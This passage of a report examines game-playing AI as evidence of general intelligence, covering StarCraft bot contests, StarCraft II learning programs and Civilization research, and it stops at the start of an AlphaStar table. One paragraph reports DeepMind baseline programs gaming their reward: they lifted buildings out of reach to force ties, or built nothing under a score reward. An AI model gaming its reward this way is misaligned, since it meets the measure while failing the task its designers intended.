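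### How far a win should change an observer's mind

A result is evidence for one explanation whenever it would have been less likely under the others, and how much less likely determines the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that, because a program could have produced correct answers in other ways, benchmarks have no value for inferring general intelligence from those answers.

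The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a program's methods are general, meaning that they would also do well on unfamiliar tasks with little extra engineering, and an 80 percent chance that they are narrow. The laboratory announced its game years ago and has put a large team and a great deal of computing power into winning. General methods would have a 90 percent chance of winning. Narrow methods would have a 60 percent chance, because so much effort has gone into this one game.

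Of 1,000 such projects, 200 would use general methods, and 180 of these would win. The other 800 would use narrow methods, and 480 of these would win. Of the 660 winners, 180 would have general methods, so a win raises the observer's estimate only from 20 to 27 percent.

Next, the observer gives the same program a game that neither it nor its developers have seen before. This is harder for any program, so general methods now win only half the time. Narrow methods win only 2 percent of the time, because nobody could prepare them for it. Of the 1,000 projects, 100 with general methods and 16 with narrow methods win. A win now raises the estimate to 86 percent, even though general methods are less likely to win this game than the announced one.

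The table adds two other levels of effort. All four rows start from the same 20 percent.

| Test | Chance of a win, general methods | Chance of a win, narrow methods | Estimate after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game never met before | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| Announced game, small effort | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Announced game, large effort | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Announced game, enormous effort | 95% | 90% | 21% |

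How strongly a win suggests a general method depends on the ratio between a general method's chance of winning and a narrow method's. More effort aimed at an announced game raises both chances, but it helps narrow methods more, because general ones would often have won anyway. As both chances approach 100 percent, a win gives almost no evidence about which kind of method won. An observer therefore also needs to know how much computing power, human data and hand-written knowledge went into the program.

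If the program instead loses the announced game despite the large effort, the estimate falls from 20 to about 6 percent, because general methods would probably have won. This is the necessity claim expressed as a probability, and it assumes that a general intelligence could have reached the target.

The second test works only if the game is unfamiliar. A new game that closely resembles an old one, or whose strategy guide was in the training data, belongs further down the table. Several unfamiliar games are better than one, but only if they differ enough that a single narrow trick can't win them all. Researchers have since built tests of this kind for current models.

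### The defence of single-game milestones

Still, a milestone at one famous game is hard to fake, which may not be true of a broad benchmark. The rules are public, the game determines the winner, and the opponent is trying to find weaknesses. A program may have already seen the answers to exam questions, but it can't look up what a human opponent will do next. People quickly exposed weaknesses in OpenAI Five once public games let them experiment freely.

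Famous games also allow a program to be compared with expert human players. In 1991 and 1992, IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon played more than a hundred games against some of the world's best players. Its last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Because experts understood the game so well, they could also tell that some of its opening moves were new and good, and players adopted them. TD-Gammon had learned by playing against itself, so this was evidence that it had found moves that people had not programmed into it.

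Canaan and colleagues list several ways in which a match between a program and a person can be unfair, including differences in experience, stored knowledge and computing power. They conclude that nobody can infer human-level intelligence from success in any single game. But a match that isn't perfectly fair can still show that a program has reached a level of play that no earlier program had.

The best argument for milestones is that a hard target may force researchers to find new methods. The record is mixed. Schaul and colleagues say that researchers expected serious progress in chess to produce many insights and techniques for real-world problems, but that it did not. Go turned out better. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat its predecessor, AlphaGo. Later that year, AlphaZero used a similar design to beat the top programs in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.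 According to Canaan and colleagues, researchers often follow a milestone by making the system less dependent on human knowledge, quicker to learn and easier to apply to similar problems.

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, accept that such wins are impressive and motivate research. They object that usually only one winning program exists, and that it combines several methods and costs too much for other researchers to test thoroughly. They give AlphaStar as an example.

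In 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing, and found some that people had missed. To do this, the researchers had to recast the problem as a game and train a new program, AlphaTensor, to play it.

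## StarCraft up to late 2018

Until 2017, nearly every program that could play a full game of StarCraft was a scripted bot for Brood War. Hobbyists, students and university researchers wrote these bots and entered them in yearly contests against one another. Matches against skilled people were rare. In the year after DeepMind and Blizzard released their StarCraft II tools in August 2017, several laboratories tried to train programs to play that game.

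### Inside a Brood War bot

Brood War had no official interface for programs, so the developers of BWAPI had to reverse engineer the game, working out from the finished product how it stores data and takes orders. Weber (2019), in *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?*, attributes some of BWAPI's faults to this. A bot that uses BWAPI receives a list of the units its side can see, with details such as type, position and health, and sends back orders unit by unit. It can watch all its bases and armies at once, while a person sees one screen at a time and has to move the camera. StarCraft II has a similar unit-list interface as well as one that imitates a human player's screen, and Vinyals and colleagues say that using the unit-list interface counts as "cheating" in a comparison with people.

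*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes fifteen bots that were active in 2017. Most of these bots divide the game into the same few jobs. More than ten other bots started from UAlbertaBot, which Churchill wrote.

A bot first needs a build order, a list of what to produce and in what sequence. In the "4-pool", an extreme Zerg build order, the player constructs the building that allows Zerglings (small, cheap fighters) before training any extra workers. The Zerglings arrive when most opponents have hardly any defence, but if the attack fails, the attacker has only a tiny economy. Most bots choose from a handful of openings that their programmers wrote in advance. UAlbertaBot works out its build orders during the game, using a search program that looks for a quick way to reach a given goal. LetaBot's programmer had it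 extract build orders from articles on Liquipedia, a wiki for players.

A bot's scouts check the places where the enemy might have bases, and the bot records every enemy building they find. Some bots also try to identify the enemy's plan. Steamhammer uses its records of earlier games against each opponent to predict the plan before the game starts, then checks the prediction against what its scouts see.

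When two armies meet, the bot has to decide whether to fight. Many bots first simulate the battle by copying the nearby units of both sides into a simplified model of combat. They attack if their side wins the simulation and retreat otherwise. The simulation needs an assumption about what the enemy will do. CherryPi, a bot from Facebook's AI laboratory, assumes that every enemy unit will attack whatever is closest to it.

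The bot then groups its soldiers into squads and gives each squad a task, such as defending a base. Simple rules control the individual units, for example by making a damaged soldier step back while the others keep firing. In Iron, the AIIDE winner in 2016, each unit instead chooses for itself which of 25 behaviours to follow, and all units share the aim of reaching and destroying the enemy's main base.

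### The yearly contests

Ben Weber, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first contest in 2010 at the Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE) conference. The organizers started each game by hand on two laptops. A large team from Berkeley won the main event with Overmind, a Zerg bot known for its use of Mutalisks, fast flying units.

The University of Alberta took over the contest in 2011 and made three lasting changes. New software ran the games automatically, so the contest could run 2,340 games instead of about 60. Entrants had to let the organizers publish their code, which allowed newcomers to build on earlier bots. From 2012, bots could save files between rounds and use them to learn which openings worked against each opponent.

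Two other contests began in 2011. The one at the Computational Intelligence in Games conference (CIG) at first kept its maps secret to encourage bots that could play on any map. The organizers ended the secrecy in 2016 because entrants had made little use of map knowledge anyway. The Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT) started as coursework for 50 students in Bratislava and soon opened to everyone. It broadcasts its games online and runs a ladder for most of the year, where programmers can test new versions of their bots.

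All three contests stayed with Brood War. Churchill and Kelly (2017), in *2017 Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results*, said this was because StarCraft II's licence banned bots.

In 2017 the AIIDE contest had 28 entrants. They played 41,580 games over two weeks, with about 110 games between each pair. The top six were:

| Place | Bot | Made by | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZZZKBot | Chris Coxe | 83.11% |
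| 2 | PurpleWave | Dan Gant | 82.35% |
| 3 | Iron | Igor Dimitrijevic | 81.52% |
| 4 | cpac | 13 people at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 71.01% |
| 5 | Microwave | Micky Holdorf | 70.86% |
| 6 | CherryPi | Facebook | 69.08% |

Individuals working independently took the first three places. Facebook had eight people working on CherryPi, according to Firstpost's *Facebooks first AI bot for StarCraft Brood War lost*. Iron led for most of the contest but played the same opening every time and learned nothing between games. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which kept adjusting their choice of strategy, overtook Iron around round 85 of 110.

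ZZZKBot won with four simple attacks, including the 4-pool. It never built a second base and had almost no rules for controlling units in a fight. Coxe called it a "cheesy N-trick pony" whose only strength was that many other bots couldn't cope with early attacks.

The 2018 winner, SAIDA, was much more sophisticated. In 2017 Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, held an internal programming contest on StarCraft. Some of the best entrants then persuaded the company to let them try for a world championship, and eight developers started work in January 2018. According to Samsung SDS's *SAIDA Bot*, they started from UAlbertaBot and completely restructured it. SAIDA plays Terran, adapts its strategy to the enemy's, and uses what its scouts find to time its attacks.

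*AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned* shows how far ahead SAIDA was. Steamhammer won only 3 of their 100 games, although it correctly predicted that SAIDA would begin with a factory and tried three openings designed to counter this, then others.

CherryPi came second. By then Facebook's researchers had given it a neural network that chose among 25 build orders and could switch between them during a game. They trained the network on 2.8 million games, and training it to also estimate which enemy units were out of sight improved its results. Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI* that CherryPi won 60 to 70 percent of test games against two other strong bots, Locutus and McRave. AIUR, an older bot that had come second in 2012, won only 2 of its 100 contest games against CherryPi, according to *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*.

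The press, including MIT Technology Review in *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout*, reported the result as a win for old methods over new ones. The contest wasn't a clean test of that, because people had also written most of CherryPi by hand, including the build orders its network chose from.

### Why a ranking of bots shows only relative strength

A bot's win percentage depends on which other bots enter. In 2017 ZZZKBot finished 25 wins ahead of PurpleWave. Since each bot played every other bot about 110 times, adding or removing one entrant could have changed the winner.

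The results also had a good deal of rock-paper-scissors in them, with some bots beating others ranked above them. Churchill and Kelly found that they could arrange the top ten in a circle, with each bot beating the next. McRave, in seventh place, had a winning record against ZZZKBot, which came first. In the 2018 CIG contest, ZZZKBot came seventh, but *CIG 2018 detailed results are out* notes that it was the only bot with a winning record against Locutus, the champion.

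The organizers keep some old bots in the contest to measure progress from year to year. These bots generally do worse each time. Overkill, for instance, came third in both AIIDE and CIG in 2015, and the same version came eighteenth in CIG in 2018. This comparison is uncertain, however, because *CIG 2018* found signs that Overkill was not working properly that year.

Matches against old bots can show only that newer ones have become better at beating bots. If all the bots share a weakness that none of them exploits, the contests won't reveal it. Programmers also design their bots for the opponents they expect to meet. Coxe writes on his page for *ZZZKBot* that he designed it to compete against other bots, not people. Only games against people could show how well bots played by human standards.

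### Bots against people

On 31 October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul held a match between bots and Song Byung-gu, a 29-year-old professional and one of the world's best players. His opponents were ZZZKBot, the Norwegian bot tscmoo, Sejong's own MJBot and CherryPi. Song won all four games. *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft—for Now* (Kim and Lee, 2017) called it the world's first contest between AI systems and professional players. The top bot at the first AIIDE contest had already played an exhibition match against =DoGo=, a competitor from the 2001 World Cyber Games.

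Tyson (2017), in *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*, reported that Song needed only 27 minutes for all four games, the longest of which lasted ten and a half. Song won even though the organizers hadn't limited the bots to human speed, so quick clicking clearly wasn't enough to beat a professional.

Two amateurs also took part. Čertický and colleagues, one of whom led the Sejong team, describe them as a novice and a middle-level player, with ladder ratings of about 1100 and 1500. Each played one game against ZZZKBot, tscmoo and MJBot. The bots won five of the six games. The novice won the other against MJBot, which had a bug that stopped it from finishing the game.

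Six games against two people are too few to say exactly where the bots stood among amateurs. Single games also gave ZZZKBot no chance to learn which of its attacks worked best against an opponent. A longer series might have helped the human players even more, though, because they could have studied the bots' habits.

Beating a newcomer at StarCraft may never have been very difficult for a bot. Korzekwa (2020), of the research group AI Impacts, talked to people who write tournament bots and got the impression that a bot could have done it without cheating as early as 1998, though he calls this uncertain.

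The bots looked weaker on the human ladder than in the Sejong games. On iCCup, a Brood War ladder that grades players from D up to A, the best bots reached D or D+, while average amateurs were between C+ and B. These grades came from the 2013 survey by Ontañón and colleagues, so they don't reflect the improvements of the following five years, although Xu, Kuang and colleagues still quoted them in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (2018). Čertický and colleagues put the strongest bots of 2017 at "an amateur human level".

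Expert players pointed out that most bots chose a plan at the start and followed it to the end, even if scouting showed that the opponent was doing something unexpected. People could also spot a bot's habit and exploit it within one game. One player noticed that a bot chased any Zergling that came near its army, so he led the army all over the map with a single Zergling while he prepared his final attack. The bot may well have calculated correctly each time that its army could beat one Zergling, but it had no way to detect that the chase was helping its opponent win.

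### Learning to choose a strategy in Brood War

Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Bilibili, thought fixed plans were an important reason bots lagged behind people. They built a Zerg bot called LastOrder, in which a neural network chose among 54 large actions, such as training Zerglings, adding a base or attacking with Mutalisks. Hand-written rules then carried out each action. The network also received a record of enemy buildings the bot had seen earlier.

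Xu and colleagues trained LastOrder on 1,000 machines, which played 500 games at a time against the 28 bots from the 2017 AIIDE contest. In a smaller experiment with six opponents, rewarding only wins left LastOrder's win rate against one of them, Ximp, at about zero throughout training. Ximp defends heavily and then attacks with Carriers, large and expensive warships, so a beginner never wins by luck. The researchers therefore based the reward on the difference between the two sides' in-game scores at the end, so that a narrow loss earned a higher reward than a crushing one. LastOrder then learned to expand quickly while Ximp was defending and to build Scourges, small flying units that are effective against Carriers. After a day of training, it won nearly every game against Ximp.

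Against the full set of 28 bots, LastOrder won 83 percent of 8,000 games. That is about the same as ZZZKBot's winning score in 2017, but LastOrder had trained against these opponents, and they couldn't learn between games. Xu and colleagues entered the same version in the 2018 contest, where it came eleventh out of 25. Some newer bots controlled their units so well that LastOrder couldn't beat them even with a better strategy. It also lost to new Terran bots, and Xu and colleagues pointed out that only four of its 28 training opponents had played Terran. Much of what it had learned applied to particular opponents rather than to Brood War in general.

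### DeepMind's first results on StarCraft II

Along with the tools, Vinyals and colleagues published baselines, first results that other researchers can try to improve on. They wanted to see how far standard reinforcement learning would get without hand-written strategy. Their programs received simplified maps, each showing one property such as terrain height or unit type, and chose which actions to take and where on the screen to click. The programs acted about 180 times a minute, a reasonable rate for an intermediate player.

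The researchers tried three network designs. The first came from earlier work on Atari games, the second kept more detail about where things were on the screen, and the third added memory to the second. For each task, they trained every design 100 times with different settings.

The tasks included seven mini-games, each testing one part of StarCraft. The table compares the average score of the best trained network with those of a program acting at random, a DeepMind game tester who played at novice level, and a grandmaster (a player in StarCraft II's top league).

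| Mini-game | Random | Best network | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a soldier to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect scattered minerals with two soldiers | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and kill hidden Zerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Fight Roaches (tougher Zerg soldiers) | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Fight Zerglings and exploding Banelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Mine minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
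| Build an economy and train marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The networks played at about a novice's level on only three of the seven mini-games, although Vinyals and colleagues summarized the results as "comparable to a novice player". The networks did worst on the last mini-game, which is the closest to a real match because the player has to build several things in the right order before any marine appears. The best trained network averaged 6 marines, compared with 138 for the novice. Simply trying out networks with random settings and keeping the best did slightly better than training, with 8.

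In the full game, the programs played Terran against Terran on the tournament map Abyssal Reef. None of them learned to win a single game, even against the easiest of the ten built-in opponents. When the reward depended only on the result, the most successful program avoided losing by lifting its buildings into the air, as Terrans can, and keeping them out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. When the reward was the running score for economy and army, most programs left their first workers mining and built nothing.

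Progress on the mini-games was faster. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that DeepMind's programs had reached professional level on a few of them by September 2018. Researchers took a different approach to the full game.

### Making the full game smaller

Sun and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, argued that a program learning by trial and error wastes most of its effort discovering things that a person reads in the tutorial or doesn't need to think about. For example, a Zerg player who wants Roaches must first build a Roach Warren. The timing matters a great deal, but the choice of worker and the exact location usually don't.

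Sun and colleagues therefore wrote 165 "macro actions" by hand for their first program, TStarBot1. If the network chose to build a Roach Warren, a script checked the prerequisites, picked a worker at random and found a valid place. Another 100 of the macro actions moved the army between regions of the map, and scripts controlled the soldiers in battle. In the experiments, they cut these 100 to three, which left the network with 68 choices, compared with about 100 million for the baseline programs. TStarBot1 also made only one choice about every two seconds, so a game took between 300 and 1,200 decisions.

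With these changes, TStarBot1 could learn from a reward for winning or losing alone. It trained for one or two days against a mixture of built-in opponents, using one GPU, and 3,840 CPU cores to run games in parallel. It needed about 7 million games to win at least three-quarters of the time against level 10, the strongest of the three levels that cheat. In the final tests, the better of its two versions won 90 percent of games against level 7, the strongest that doesn't cheat, and 81 percent against level 10. All the games were Zerg against Zerg on Abyssal Reef, with the fog of war on.

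A program that picked among the macro actions at random won 13 percent of its games against the level 1 built-in opponent and none against any higher level, so TStarBot1 had learned something important about which actions to use and when. But a program could also beat the built-in opponents without learning. Tencent's second program, TStarBot2, used hand-written rules throughout, in modules much like UAlbertaBot's, and won 90 percent of its games against level 10.

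Both programs did much worse against people. In an informal test against players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, which are above the middle of the human ladder but well below professional level, TStarBot1 won 2 games and lost 9, and TStarBot2 won 2 and lost 7. StarCraft II players had estimated on a forum that the level-10 built-in opponent was about as good as Platinum or Diamond players. If so, a program could usually beat that opponent and still lose most of its games to people of similar strength. TStarBot1 relied on an early rush with Zerglings, and once a person had worked this out, it lost every time. The rush also beat TStarBot2, which had no defence against it. The built-in opponents vary their play much less than people do, so playing them did little to make TStarBot1 learn other strategies.

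In the same month, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results with far less computing power. The team, at Nanjing University, trained its program on a single machine with four graphics processors. To find useful macro actions, they searched recordings of expert games for common sequences of clicks, but they still had to code each sequence by hand.

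Every eight seconds, a controller in their program chose between managing the base and fighting. A separate network for the chosen job then picked a macro action every second. The researchers trained the program against easy opponents first, then against harder ones in stages, up to level 7. They also added rewards for things such as building workers and soldiers, because rewarding only the game's result worked poorly at the higher levels.

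They made the game itself easier too. The program played Protoss against Terran on Simple64, a small practice map, with a 15-minute limit. It used only two kinds of soldier and never built a second base.

Pang and colleagues compared three ways of attacking. In the first, the army followed a fixed list of likely enemy base locations, drawn from human knowledge of the map. In the second, a network chose where to go. The third combined the two and won 93 percent of games against level 7. The list alone did as well as or better than the network alone at all ten levels, partly because the network often failed to find the enemy's last buildings and tied.

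The table sets the full-game results side by side.

| Program | Races and map | Won against level 7 | Won against level 10 | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind baselines (2017) | Terran v Terran, Abyssal Reef | No wins even against the easiest level | – | No strategy or macro actions |
| TStarBot1 | Zerg v Zerg, Abyssal Reef | 90% | 81% | Macro actions and control of soldiers |
| TStarBot2 | Zerg v Zerg, Abyssal Reef | 99% | 90% | Everything |
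| Pang and colleagues, combined version | Protoss v Terran, Simple64 | 93% | 43% | Code for macro actions, extra rewards, list of targets |

Within about a year, learning programs went from no wins to beating opponents that cheat. Much of the improvement came from people making the problem smaller, and each program had learned only one of the six race pairings, on one map.

### The organisations involved and the level reached

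By the autumn of 2018, several large organisations had serious StarCraft projects. DeepMind and Blizzard had the most visible one, and their 2017 paper has 25 authors, seven of them from Blizzard. Tencent's paper has eleven. A Facebook team had built CherryPi, developers at Samsung SDS had built SAIDA, and thirteen people at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built cpac. Bilibili had used a thousand machines to train LastOrder. Alibaba had also published StarCraft research, but on small battles rather than the full game.

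In November 2018, the best Brood War bots could beat beginners and some intermediate players but were far weaker than professionals. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues wrote that spring in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2018) that people were "still much stronger", and Weber also recalls a large gap. In StarCraft II, the best published learning programs could usually beat the built-in opponents on one map with one pairing of races, but lost most games against good amateurs. No program had beaten a professional in a public match of the full game in either version. AlphaStar did so in matches that DeepMind held that December and made public in January.

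## Civilization up to 2018

By the end of 2018, researchers had done much less with Civilization than with StarCraft. Most studies modified the game's built-in computer opponent so that a learning program made just one of its decisions. In the most ambitious study, a program played whole games with help from the official manual, but only against the built-in opponent. In 2016, a company announced that its program had beaten people, but it gave few details.

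### The built-in opponents

The computer opponents in these games are scripted bots. Wender and Watson, in *Using Reinforcement Learning for City Site Selection in the Turn-Based Strategy Game*, describe how the one in Civilization IV decides where to settle. It gives every square a "founding value" based on the resources nearby and on how close the square is to water, friendly cities and enemies. Chance has almost no effect on its early moves. When three copies of this opponent played each other on the same map, each repeated the same moves for the first 50 turns of every game.

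Similar formulas can decide what to build. *KI-Nachhilfe aus Deutschland* (Deppe, 2016) describes a computer opponent that hobby programmer Alexander Stumpp wrote for Pandora, a Civilization-like game set on an alien planet. The program compares each building's cost with the income it will bring, and favours whichever will pay for itself soonest. A defensive tower brings in no money, so Stumpp gave it an imaginary income.

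Built-in opponents often have advantages that human players don't get. According to a forum post, *Didn't love Freeciv*, Freeciv's opponent sees the whole map, changes its government without the usual period of anarchy and ignores the limits on tax rates. Its soldiers fight by the same rules as everyone else's.

These advantages don't improve the opponent's decisions. An opponent that paid half price for every building would grow faster but still build the wrong things. Pandora's hardest level used to give the computer massive bonuses. After Stumpp improved the computer's decision rules, the hardest level without bonuses was more difficult than the old level with them.

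Experienced players can beat many such opponents at once. In the Freeciv Wiki's *How I beat 11 AIs on a large map*, one player describes doing so in an early version of Freeciv.

### Learning one decision

In 2008, Wender and Watson used reinforcement learning to choose city sites in Civilization IV. The built-in AI still did everything else, including deciding when to train settlers. Each time the program founded a city, it received a reward equal to the average rise in its game score per turn since it founded the previous city. It kept a table of how good each site had turned out to be, given the cities it already had.

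Every game used the same starting positions on the same small map, which had about 300 squares suitable for a city. The learning program played against two ordinary built-in opponents. In the first experiment, games stopped after 50 turns, an eighth of the maximum length, when a player had at most two cities. At first the program chose nine out of ten city sites at random, and it gradually reduced that share to one in ten. It needed more than 2,000 games to overtake the built-in AI's score.

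In the second experiment, games lasted 100 turns, long enough for up to five cities. There were now millions of times more possible combinations of sites, but the program played only 1,500 games. It did better than random choice but much worse than the built-in AI. Wender and Watson acknowledged that what it learned applied only to that map, because good land would be in different places on another map. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into Strategy Games* (Wender, 2009) later compared four learning algorithms on the same task.

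Other projects were similarly narrow. *Combining Model-Based Meta-Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning for Adapting Game-Playing Agents* (2008) describes an experiment in defending a single Freeciv city. In December 2018, three Stanford students, Arcidiacono, Dominic and Heru, reported in *HUBERT, Our FreeCiv AI* on a program that chose what each Freeciv city should produce, while the default AI moved the units and handled diplomacy. They tried training HUBERT with ordinary reinforcement learning, and then with the addition of a simple genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. In the second method, several copies of HUBERT learned while playing against each other, and the highest scorer's settings became the starting point for the next round, with small random changes to some of the copies.

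Both methods did worse than an opponent that chose at random. The students had been rewarding each choice by how much the score rose a certain number of turns later, and many buildings take a long time to raise it. They then dropped the genetic algorithm and rewarded every choice with the score after 75 turns, which worked better. HUBERT finished with a higher score than the random player in 70 of 100 games. It beat the easy AI in 54, the medium AI in 57 and the hard AI in 40. With only 100 games, luck can easily shift a result by five games or more, so HUBERT was roughly level with the easy and medium AIs and probably a little worse than the hard one. Since the default AI made HUBERT's other decisions, these results are weak evidence of how well it could play Civilization as a whole.

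HUBERT sensibly learned to favour producing settlers strongly at the start, then less each turn as free land became scarcer. The genetic algorithm's failure is weak evidence about such methods in general, because the students kept only one winner per round and had little training time.

### Learning from the manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) wanted a program to use advice from a game manual without anyone translating it into code. The Civilization II manual, for example, includes the advice that a river is a good place for a city. They had published early versions in 2011. Their program played Freeciv against one built-in opponent at the Normal level, the third of five, on a map of 1,000 squares, the smallest allowed.

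The program chose its moves by Monte Carlo search, which means simulating many possible futures and comparing the results. Before each turn, it copied the current game and played the copy forward for 20 turns against the built-in AI. It then rated the outcome by dividing its own game score by the opponent's. After 500 simulations, it returned to the real game and made the moves that had produced the best average result.

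A player had about 18 units with 15 possible actions each, or 15¹⁸ (about 10²¹) combinations, so 500 random attempts would have covered almost none of them. To narrow the search, the program chose each unit's action independently of the other units' actions. It also used a neural network to estimate how good each action was, and mostly followed these estimates in the simulated games, with an occasional random move in case they were wrong.

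The manual came in when the network made its estimates. The network first picked the sentence that seemed most relevant to the situation and the action under consideration. It then labelled each word in the sentence as describing an action, describing a situation or being background. Finally, it calculated the action's value:

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a, y, z)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, y is the chosen sentence, and z is the set of word labels. The function f turns these into a long list of features, such as "the action is irrigating, and the sentence has 'irrigate' as an action word". Each feature has a weight in w, and Q is the weighted sum.

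After each simulated game, the program compared Q with the actual result, R, and adjusted the network:

change in each parameter = α × (R − Q) × (effect of that parameter on Q)

The learning rate α, set at 0.0001, keeps each change small. For example, the settlers might be near a city when the network chooses a sentence that recommends irrigating the land. If simulated games in which they irrigate turn out better than the network predicted, the weight linking the action to the word "irrigate" goes up. The same correction makes the network more likely to choose helpful sentences and label them usefully. Nobody supplied the meanings of the sentences, but 135 of the game's 256 labels for things such as terrain and units also appeared in the manual, which helped the program begin linking the text to the game.

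The program discarded all this learning at the end of each turn and started over. Branavan and colleagues found that carrying it over to the next turn didn't help, possibly because a new technology can change the game so much.

Full games could last for days, so the main test counted only wins within 100 turns. Each version of the program played 200 games in this test, and three versions also played 100 full-length games each.

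| Version of the program | Won within 100 turns | Won in full-length games |
|---|---|---|
| No manual, simple linear formula | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| No manual, neural network | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Neural network, scrambled manual | 40.3% | – |
| Neural network, real manual, no word labels | 46.7% | – |
| Neural network, real manual, word labels | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Most of the games the full program hadn't won after 100 turns were unfinished, and it had lost only 5.9 percent. The built-in AI never beat a copy of itself in that time. The win rates for full-length games are lower than those in the 2011 papers, which were too high because a bug made Freeciv crash more often in games the program was losing.

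The most informative comparison is with the scrambled manual, which contained the same words in random order, so the network was just as large but had no readable advice. Scrambled text still raised the win rate from 26.1 to 40.3 percent, about half of the full program's improvement. The real text added another 13.4 points. Branavan and colleagues emphasize the 34-point gain in full-length games but report no scrambled-manual result for those, so some of that gain may also have come from the larger network.

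Other tests support the conclusion that the text itself helped. The win rate rose steadily as the researchers supplied more of the manual. When they withheld information about grammar, the rate fell to 39.6 percent, about the same as with scrambled text. The program got that information from separate software, the Stanford parser, rather than learning it by playing.

The researchers also mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the Wall Street Journal. In the first 25 turns, the program chose a sentence from the manual 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Over all 100 turns, this dropped to 71.8 percent. The manual is for first-time players and has little advice about later stages, so a program that stopped using it after turn 50 won just as often. The program was less accurate at labeling words, choosing the correct one of three labels 45.1 percent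 of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

The program had therefore learned useful connections between words and the game, which is a small part of understanding language. It used one sentence from the manual for each action, so it couldn't combine two pieces of advice into a plan. All versions settled on the same basic strategy of building an army early and rushing the enemy's cities, and the manual helped the program carry it out better. More complicated strategies often need several units to work together, which the program couldn't learn because it treated each unit separately.

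Its wins are also weak evidence of how it would have done against people. In its simulated games, it could observe how a copy of its actual opponent would respond to each move, 500 times per turn, which would be impossible with a human opponent. Branavan and colleagues didn't test the program against human players. The built-in AI wasn't trivial to beat, though, since they mention that some newcomers found even its lowest level too hard.

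### The claim of "high-human" play in 2016

An online encyclopedia's list of AI milestones includes Freeciv as a game in which programs reached a "high-human" level, defined as better than most people, in 2016. Its source is a December 2016 TechCrunch article about HIRO, a program from the Frankfurt company Arago. The list's claim is stronger than the article's headline, which is that HIRO "can now beat some human players".

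Arago mainly automated computer operations for other companies. Its founder, Chris Boos, told Deppe that Civilization was a good way to demonstrate the technology to managers, many of whom had played it. From August 2016, volunteers played Freeciv online while Arago employees recorded their moves and asked for the reasons. Arago stored the answers as small pieces of advice, such as where to build a city or when to declare war, and HIRO combined them to make decisions. Early on, HIRO built a submarine in a small lake in response to an invasion by armoured infantry. By November it was winning nearly every match "at the highest level", according to Deppe, but it had not yet played the final against human players.

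In a press release that December, *Arago's Artificial Intelligence Platform HIRO Beats Human*, Arago (2016) announced that HIRO had defeated human players, but didn't give the number of games, the opponents' strength or the rules of the matches. Digital Trends, crediting TechCrunch, reported that HIRO had beaten 80 percent of its human opponents, and the Stanford students later repeated the figure, but none of these sources independently confirms Arago's claim.

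Even if the 80 percent figure is correct, it could mean four people out of five or 80 out of 100, and those people could have been experts or beginners. HIRO may have been good at Freeciv, but the published information doesn't show that it was better than most players, so the "high-human" rating lacks adequate support.

Arago had promised to let others examine its work to some extent. In the forum thread *Want to Help Create a Better AI?*, the user mir3x reposted an invitation in which the company said it would like to give the Freeciv community its computer opponent once the program could beat the best players. In June 2018 another user asked whether Arago had ever done so, and nobody on the thread answered.

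### Why Civilization got less attention

StarCraft II had an official interface for programs, but Civilization IV's publisher released only part of the game's code, more than 100,000 lines with few explanatory comments. Wender and Watson had to build their own way of restarting games automatically. Microsoft's *Reinforcement-Learning Infrastructure for ‘Civilization IV’* (2009) offered a small package for connecting learning programs to the game. Freeciv's code was completely open, but Branavan and colleagues had to modify it to make it fast and stable enough for their experiments.

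The length of the games was another documented problem, and both research teams had to use shortened ones. The problem would have been worse for the methods that laboratories were using on StarCraft by 2018. If a game of Freeciv took an hour of computing time, 1,000 machines would take almost ten months to play the 7 million games that TStarBot1 needed.

The different routes to victory also made it harder to decide what to reward. Branavan and colleagues couldn't simulate games to the end, so they used the game's score, which they called a noisy indicator of a civilization's strength. They thought this was one reason their program always chose a quick military attack.

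These difficulties presumably kept the large laboratories away. Another likely reason is that Civilization had few ranked players and no professional scene, so a win would have attracted less attention. Arago's 80 percent would have meant much more if its opponents had held public ladder ratings.

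## How AlphaStar was trained and which parts mattered

A win is better evidence of general methods when it took little computing power, human data and hand-written knowledge. DeepMind used a great deal of computing power and human data for AlphaStar. It built two main versions. The earlier one played professionals in December 2018, and DeepMind described it in a blog post in January 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in October 2019, describes the later version, which reached the top league on the official ladder with all three races.

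| | December 2018 version | October 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
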